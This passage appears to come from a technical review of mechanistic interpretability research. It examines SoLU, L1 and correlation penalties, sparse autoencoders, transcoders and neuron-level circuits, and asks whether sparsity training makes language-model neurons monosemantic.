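The strength of this preference depends on the scale of the values. If they are very large, the largest gets a share of almost 1 and SoLU approaches winner-take-all. If they are all close to zero, each of the m neurons gets a share of about 1/m, and the function is nearly linear. A network could therefore weaken the competition by shrinking its values, if a later step restores their scale.

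Elhage and colleagues added such a step. With SoLU alone, their models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. They fixed this with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the activation vector and divides by its standard deviation. The models then performed like ordinary ones of between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. But the softmax denominator is the same for every neuron, so normalisation cancels it:

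LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)).

In a layer of eight neurons, suppose one feature gives a single neuron the value 4, while another gives each of four other neurons the value 2. Both features have length 4. When each occurs alone, SoLU reduces the aligned feature's length to 3.55 and the spread one's to 0.88. Normalisation then gives both activation vectors a length of √8, or 2.83, so the spread feature ends up as large as the aligned one. When both features are present, SoLU leaves 2.51 of the aligned feature and only 0.34 of the spread one, and normalisation doesn't change that ratio because it divides both by the same number. The spread feature therefore stays large mainly when no aligned feature is active.

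Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models contained these two kinds of features. To check, one of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after normalisation than before. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the result fits the calculation above.

### Human ratings of SoLU neurons

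For each of five model sizes, the researchers rated 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the matching ordinary model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that strongly activated it. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

| Model | Ordinary | SoLU with normalisation |
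|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers, four sizes | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

With 60 neurons per model, the difference between two percentages has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The gain in the 64-layer model could therefore be due to chance, but chance can't explain a gain of about 25 points at each of four sizes.

A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so some of the gain may come from normalisation. The sample of 60 neurons is too small to estimate how much.

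The ratings have two weaknesses as evidence of alignment. The researchers rated activations before normalisation, but the next layer receives them after it. They also looked only at strong activations. In a note added later, they say they have become more pessimistic about this measure, especially for designs that aim to make strong activations monosemantic. SoLU favours strong activations by design. The ratings are good evidence that SoLU made strong activations easier to interpret, but weak evidence about whether it moved most features onto single neurons.

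A toy model with known features could have settled this. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* tried SoLU, but stopped without clear results because it behaved so differently from ReLU and GELU.

### Penalties on correlated activations

Földiák's network used lateral inhibition to decorrelate its neurons, but a penalty can do the same. In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) added such a penalty when training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to favour the better of two answers. The penalty is ‖zzᵀ − I‖², where z is the normalised activations. It measures the total squared difference between their correlation matrix and the identity matrix. Adding it increased decorrelation, particularly late in training, which they take as a sign of more monosemantic neurons.

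That conclusion doesn't follow, because their measure of decorrelation doesn't change under rotation. It is one minus the cosine similarity between the activation vectors of different inputs, and a rotation R leaves every cosine unchanged. The penalty is also unchanged by rotation if each input's vector is normalised as a whole. If zzᵀ compares neurons instead of inputs, decorrelation alone still doesn't favour the neuron axes, as noted earlier for Földiák's network. The penalty may push features apart, but it doesn't favour aligning them with neurons.

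Yan and colleagues also use the variance across a vector's coordinates as a measure of sparsity, with higher variance counting as sparser. By this measure, a vector that uses every neuron can count as sparser than one of the same length that uses only one. For example, (1, −1, 1, −1) has a variance of 1, while (2, 0, 0, 0) has a variance of 0.75.

For GPT-2 models, they multiply each neuron's bias by the length of its incoming weight vector, and treat a higher product as a sign of monosemanticity. This seems to contradict the toy models, where the monosemantic neurons were the ones with negative biases. The conflict disappears if the bias reflects how crowded the features are. Suppose n features have evenly spaced directions in a plane, and a neuron should output 1 for one of them and 0 for its neighbours. It then needs a bias of

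cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1),

which is the same expression that Yan and colleagues use to interpret the product. The bias is 0 for four features, −0.45 for five and −2.4 for eight, yet the neuron responds to only one feature in each case. A very negative bias can therefore accompany both crowded features and a monosemantic neuron. None of these measures shows whether the penalty improved individual neurons.

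### L1 penalties in language models

An L1 penalty does depend on the neuron axes, and *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* applied one to models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, mainly to make them faster. Each MLP layer has 5,632 neurons with activations

h = ReLU(xW_g) ⊙ (xW_u),

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors neuron by neuron. The penalty is proportional to the average absolute value of h. The table compares versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice benchmarks.

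| Training | Active neurons per layer | Cross-entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, no penalty | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% |
| ReLU, no penalty | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| ReLU, L1 strength 0.00002 | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |
| The same, with dead neurons reset | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% |
| ReLU, L1 phased in up to 0.0003 | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9% |

At the recommended strength of 0.00002, the penalty reduced the number of active neurons by a factor of 31 and raised the loss by 1.9%. The rescaling loophole cannot explain this, because the count includes every nonzero activation. The useful range of strengths is narrow. At 0.00003, accuracy fell to 44.8%, although the paper's main text reports essentially no drop up to that strength.

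The last row shows that the timing of the penalty matters as much as its strength. A penalty of 0.0001 from the start left an average of less than one active neuron per layer. A penalty three times as strong left 108 when the researchers gradually increased it from zero between steps 5,000 and 10,000.

Dead neurons probably explain part of the difference. With a constant penalty of 0.00002, more than 30% of the neurons died, most of them early in training. Phasing in the penalty almost eliminated dead neurons. So did a reset that, after every step, moved the incoming gate weights of dead neurons a tenth of the way towards new random values.

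The three penalised models in the table have nearly the same loss, but they reached it in different ways and have different numbers of usable neurons. They resemble the toy networks with equal loss, except that nobody knows whether their neurons differ in how monosemantic they are.

The number of active neurons also varied between tokens, which a fixed k would prevent. It was low for fragments such as "doesn" and "doi", where the next token is easy to predict, and high for informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde". Within a layer, the highest count for any token was often more than ten times the average. These counts show where the model uses more neurons, but not what the neurons represent.

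These sparse neurons may not be monosemantic. The ReLU makes the first factor of h non-negative, but the second can have either sign, so one neuron can be positive for one feature and negative for another, like the shared neurons in Lecomte's autoencoder. An L1 penalty penalizes both signs equally, so it does nothing to separate the two features.

The paper also describes models that lack the second factor and cannot have negative activations. With and without the penalty, these models were almost as accurate as the others. Comparing individual neurons in the two designs would show whether the penalised models use opposite signs in this way.

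The paper reports speed, memory, energy use and accuracy. No one seems to have published a test of whether individual neurons are monosemantic in an L1-trained language model of this size. The explanation scores that Korznikov and colleagues used for top-k would be a natural start. Scoring the unpenalised ReLU model too would show how much more monosemantic the penalty made the neurons.

A smaller experiment, described in the post *sparse mlp distillation*, did look at individual neurons. It trained a wider MLP, with an L1 penalty on its activations, to imitate the MLP of an existing transformer. Some of the new neurons copied the original ones, while the others were sparse and "somewhat monosemantic". Because the new layer learned from a finished network, this result is better evidence about extracting features from an existing layer than about how L1 shapes a language model trained from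 scratch.

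## Sparsity in the network compared with dictionaries fitted afterwards

Much of the evidence that sparsity yields interpretable features comes from sparse autoencoders fitted to already trained networks. The L1 penalty or top-k selection acts on the autoencoder's latents, so, as the first section showed, the autoencoder can recover features equally well whether or not they lie along single neurons.

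In the linear cat-and-dog network, the hidden vectors are (5, 0) for a cat and (0, 5) for a dog. A dictionary with one active latent can reconstruct them perfectly with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the rotated version, the vectors are (3, −4) and (4, 3), and the directions (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) also reconstruct them perfectly. In both cases, one latent is 5 for a cat and the other is 5 for a dog. Someone who sees only the latents can't tell which network they came from, even though the neurons are monosemantic in the first network and mixed in the second.

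We can also rotate the activations and train a new dictionary. With ordinary gradient descent and random starting weights that favour no direction, every training run on the original data has an equally likely counterpart on the rotated data, and the counterpart ends with the same dictionary, rotated. With Adam the match is not exact, because its updates depend on the axes.

When a sparse autoencoder is fitted to a trained network, the sparsity selects the autoencoder's axes, not the network's. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained top-k autoencoders on the outputs of frozen image models and added an L1 penalty on the latents that top-k had not selected. For one image classifier, with k = 32, the penalty raised the latents' average monosemanticity score from 0.346 to 0.474 without reducing reconstruction quality. The classifier's weights did not change,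 so its own neurons were as polysemantic as before.

A dictionary can still provide evidence about neurons if we compare its directions with the neurons' own.

### Recovering neurons that are already known

The Sparse Transformer allows this comparison. The output of each MLP layer is a sum of at most eight vectors, one for each active neuron, so it has exactly the form that a sparse dictionary assumes. Korznikov and colleagues fitted two kinds of dictionary to the middle layer. The sparse autoencoder received the layer's output and reconstructed it. The other dictionary was a transcoder, which receives the layer's input x and predicts its output:

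ŷ = W_out · TopK(W_in x + b_in) + b_out.

Both had 8,192 latents and k = 8, like the layer itself. To score them, the researchers took each neuron's vector of outgoing weights vᵢ, found the dictionary direction rⱼ closest to it, and averaged the cosines over all N neurons:

(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, rⱼ).

A perfect dictionary would score 1. Random directions would score about 0.24 in this 256-dimensional space, because each neuron is matched to the closest of 8,192 directions.

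| Selection in the dictionary | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 8 | 0.465 | 0.709 |
| Top-k, k = 4 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| Top-k, k = 16 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| Largest latents across a whole batch | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Nested dictionaries of increasing size | 0.365 | 0.559 |

A cosine of 0.465 corresponds to an angle of 62°, and one of 0.709 to 45°. The autoencoder still had a reconstruction error of only 3.8%, compared with about 1% for the transcoder. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found the units the network uses.

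Korznikov and colleagues find the ranking surprising, since only the autoencoder receives its target as input. They suggest that an autoencoder can reconstruct well using geometrically convenient directions, while a transcoder has to reproduce the layer's computation.

The autoencoder's encoder may also be part of the problem. The autoencoder could learn the correct decoder, but its encoder has to work out from 256 numbers, in one step, which eight of 8,192 neurons were active. Suppose the outgoing vectors point in random directions, seven neurons are active at strength 1 and an eighth at 0.5. If the encoder scores each neuron by projecting the 256 numbers onto the direction of that neuron's outgoing vector, about a dozen inactive neurons will typically score above 0.5 by chance and can displace the eighth. The transcoder avoids this because it can copy the neurons' incoming weights. With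 k = 8 it can in principle copy the whole layer, but it also does better than the autoencoder in the other rows of the table, where copying the whole layer isn't possible.

This experiment covers one layer of one small model, but it shows that a mismatch between a dictionary and the neurons is weak evidence against neuron alignment, because the mismatch appeared even though the layer's output was built from single neurons.

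### Random baselines and repeated runs

Several of the same researchers had already questioned how people evaluate dictionaries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with 20 active on average. When all features were equally common, a top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while three other designs recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. When the frequencies varied widely, as they probably do in language, top-k recovered 43% and the others 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

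They then fitted dictionaries to real language models, but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. These restricted dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's answers.

This baseline is only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 with its starting position lets a direction turn by 37°, which is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a feature it was originally orthogonal to. When the directions could not move, the explained variance was 0.58, compared with 0.79 for the restricted dictionary and 0.85 for the fully trained one. The researchers present the result as a criticism of the metrics, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

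Another of their baselines is relevant to networks trained with top-k because it is close to the rotated control that the Sparse Transformer study lacks. It fixed the encoder at random and trained only the thresholds and the decoder, so each latent responded to the inputs furthest along a random direction. Only about 30% of these latents had explanation scores above 0.7, whereas the Sparse Transformer's neurons averaged 0.866. Selection along arbitrary directions therefore probably doesn't explain the Sparse Transformer's score, although the models and texts differ, and children's stories may be easier to describe.

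If a dictionary reveals the network's real features, training it again from a different random start should give the same ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared almost every time and a smaller group almost never did.

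Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of the unstable features mentioned word fragments in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

Together, the unstable features spanned much the same subspace in every run, so they were not pure noise, but their axes within it differed between runs. An L1 penalty on a hidden layer also fails to select consistent axes when the features are Gaussian with equal variance. Sparsity therefore only partly determines the axes of the latents, even though it acts on them directly.

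The amount of sparsity also affects how stable the features are. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across random starts with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and almost none with k = 256. This fits the earlier argument that top-k only weakly favours particular axes when k is well above the number of features present.

Some reports of agreement between runs need careful interpretation. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the stability of one popular design, the archetypal autoencoder, to starting every run from the same weights. The criterion for a match can also be too lenient if it considers only the decoder. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore also reports a stricter count, in which a feature matches only if its encoder and decoder have the same partner, both with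 cosines above 0.7.

### Sparse circuits made of ordinary neurons

Researchers usually fit dictionaries because they think ordinary neurons are too polysemantic to use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenged this view with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model whose activations are not restricted by top-k. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

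The experiment used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns. The sentences in a pair differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. The model's units were ranked by their effect on the choice of verb in these pairs. The highest-ranked units formed the circuit, which was tested on 40 new pairs with all other units set to their average activations. If the circuit is good, the model still prefers the correct verb in this test, but loses that preference when the circuit's units are set to their averages instead.

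About 200 MLP neurons came close to passing both tests perfectly, which was as good as circuits of the same size built from sparse autoencoder features. Two changes from earlier work made the difference:

- **Where they measured.** Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of each MLP layer's output. Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations inside the layer, just after the nonlinearity, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller.
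- **How they ranked units.** With integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients over a series of intermediate activations, neurons were still somewhat less sparse than autoencoder features. The gap closed with RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed and needs only one backward pass.

Arora and colleagues explain the first change by the privileged basis of the hidden activations, which the layer's output lacks. The 100-fold difference fits this explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the basis, because the output is also a different vector with a different number of coordinates. Tracing circuits through random directions in the hidden activations would be a cleaner test. The pattern also held in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

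They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

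Small circuits can still consist of polysemantic neurons. One of the most important neurons in the agreement circuit is positive for the English word "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Like the shared neurons in Lecomte's autoencoder, it has one use for each sign, though both of its uses involve singular words. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

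A follow-up, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested whether transcoders had been finding neurons. It searched 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models for latents whose incoming and outgoing weights both matched those of the same neuron, with cosine similarities above roughly 0.6 or 0.7. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, the share of the dictionary made up of these latents ranged from 6% in the smallest model to 37% in the largest. They accounted for more than half of all latent activations because they were active far more often than the others. They were rare in early layers of the two models examined layer by layer.

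Latents that matched a neuron were also much more likely to reappear when the researchers trained a transcoder again. In a dictionary of about 32,000 latents for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 94% of them had a close match in another run, compared with about 9% of the other latents. In a dictionary of a million, the figures were 91% and about 1%.

This is good evidence that single neurons matter in ordinary models, because a transcoder's latents can point in any direction. But a transcoder imitates the layer's computation, and the layer computes with separate neurons, so copying a neuron may just be an efficient way to imitate it. The match shows that the neuron is a natural unit of the computation, but it doesn't show that the neuron represents one recognisable feature. Stable features also don't have to be neurons, since Gerasimov and colleagues found many in GPT-2's residual stream.

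### What remains for added sparsity to improve

If ordinary neurons already give sparse circuits, training with top-k or L1 has less to add than you would expect if neurons were hopelessly polysemantic, as is usually assumed. But some weaknesses remain, including the mixed weak activations described earlier.

Ordinary neurons also seldom specialise in rare, specific features. The follow-up study tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For about 76% of them, the input that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent contained the phrase, but this was almost never true for the best neuron. That neuron could still separate texts with and without the phrase very well, but it responded even more strongly to something else. A wider layer with few active neurons might give more of these phrases their own neurons.

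Discarding weak activations after training takes less compute. The same researchers kept only the 50 or so strongest neuron activations in a layer and trained a linear map to correct the layer's output. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than a model using transcoders did, but it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. A network trained with top-k should therefore have to outperform an ordinary network pruned in this way, not just one that keeps all its weak activations.

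Unlike pruning, training for sparsity could still change which features the neurons represent. Korznikov and colleagues went in the other direction, from sparse to dense. They trained a layer of 1,024 neurons, without top-k, to reproduce the output of the 8,192 sparse neurons in the middle layer of the Sparse Transformer, with an error of 7.8%.

To see how the dense layer represented the sparse neurons, the researchers computed each dense neuron's average activation when a given sparse neuron was active, then scaled these averages to sum to 1. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total for a typical sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the total for a typical dense neuron. These figures are consistent, because the sparse layer has eight times as many neurons, and 20 dense partners for each would give 160 sparse partners per dense neuron. The four sparse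 neurons with the most influence on one dense neuron responded to the unrelated words "own", "they", "together" and "upon".

These counts may exaggerate the mixing. Up to eight sparse neurons are active at once, so the average for one of them includes responses caused by the others. The same problem affects the finding that sparse neurons often active together have similar partners in the dense layer. If two sparse neurons were always active together, their averages would be identical whatever the weights were.

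The researchers checked this more directly by comparing weights. For each dense neuron, they averaged the weight vectors of its sparse partners in proportion to their shares. This average had a typical cosine similarity of 0.60 with the dense neuron's actual weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the partners. The dense neurons therefore appear to be mixtures of sparse ones.

The dense layer lacks top-k and is also eight times narrower than the sparse layer, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. The dense layer had too few neurons to give each sparse neuron its own counterpart, even if training had favoured this. Repeating the imitation with 8,192 dense neurons would show whether the features stay on single neurons without top-k when the layer is wide enough to hold them.
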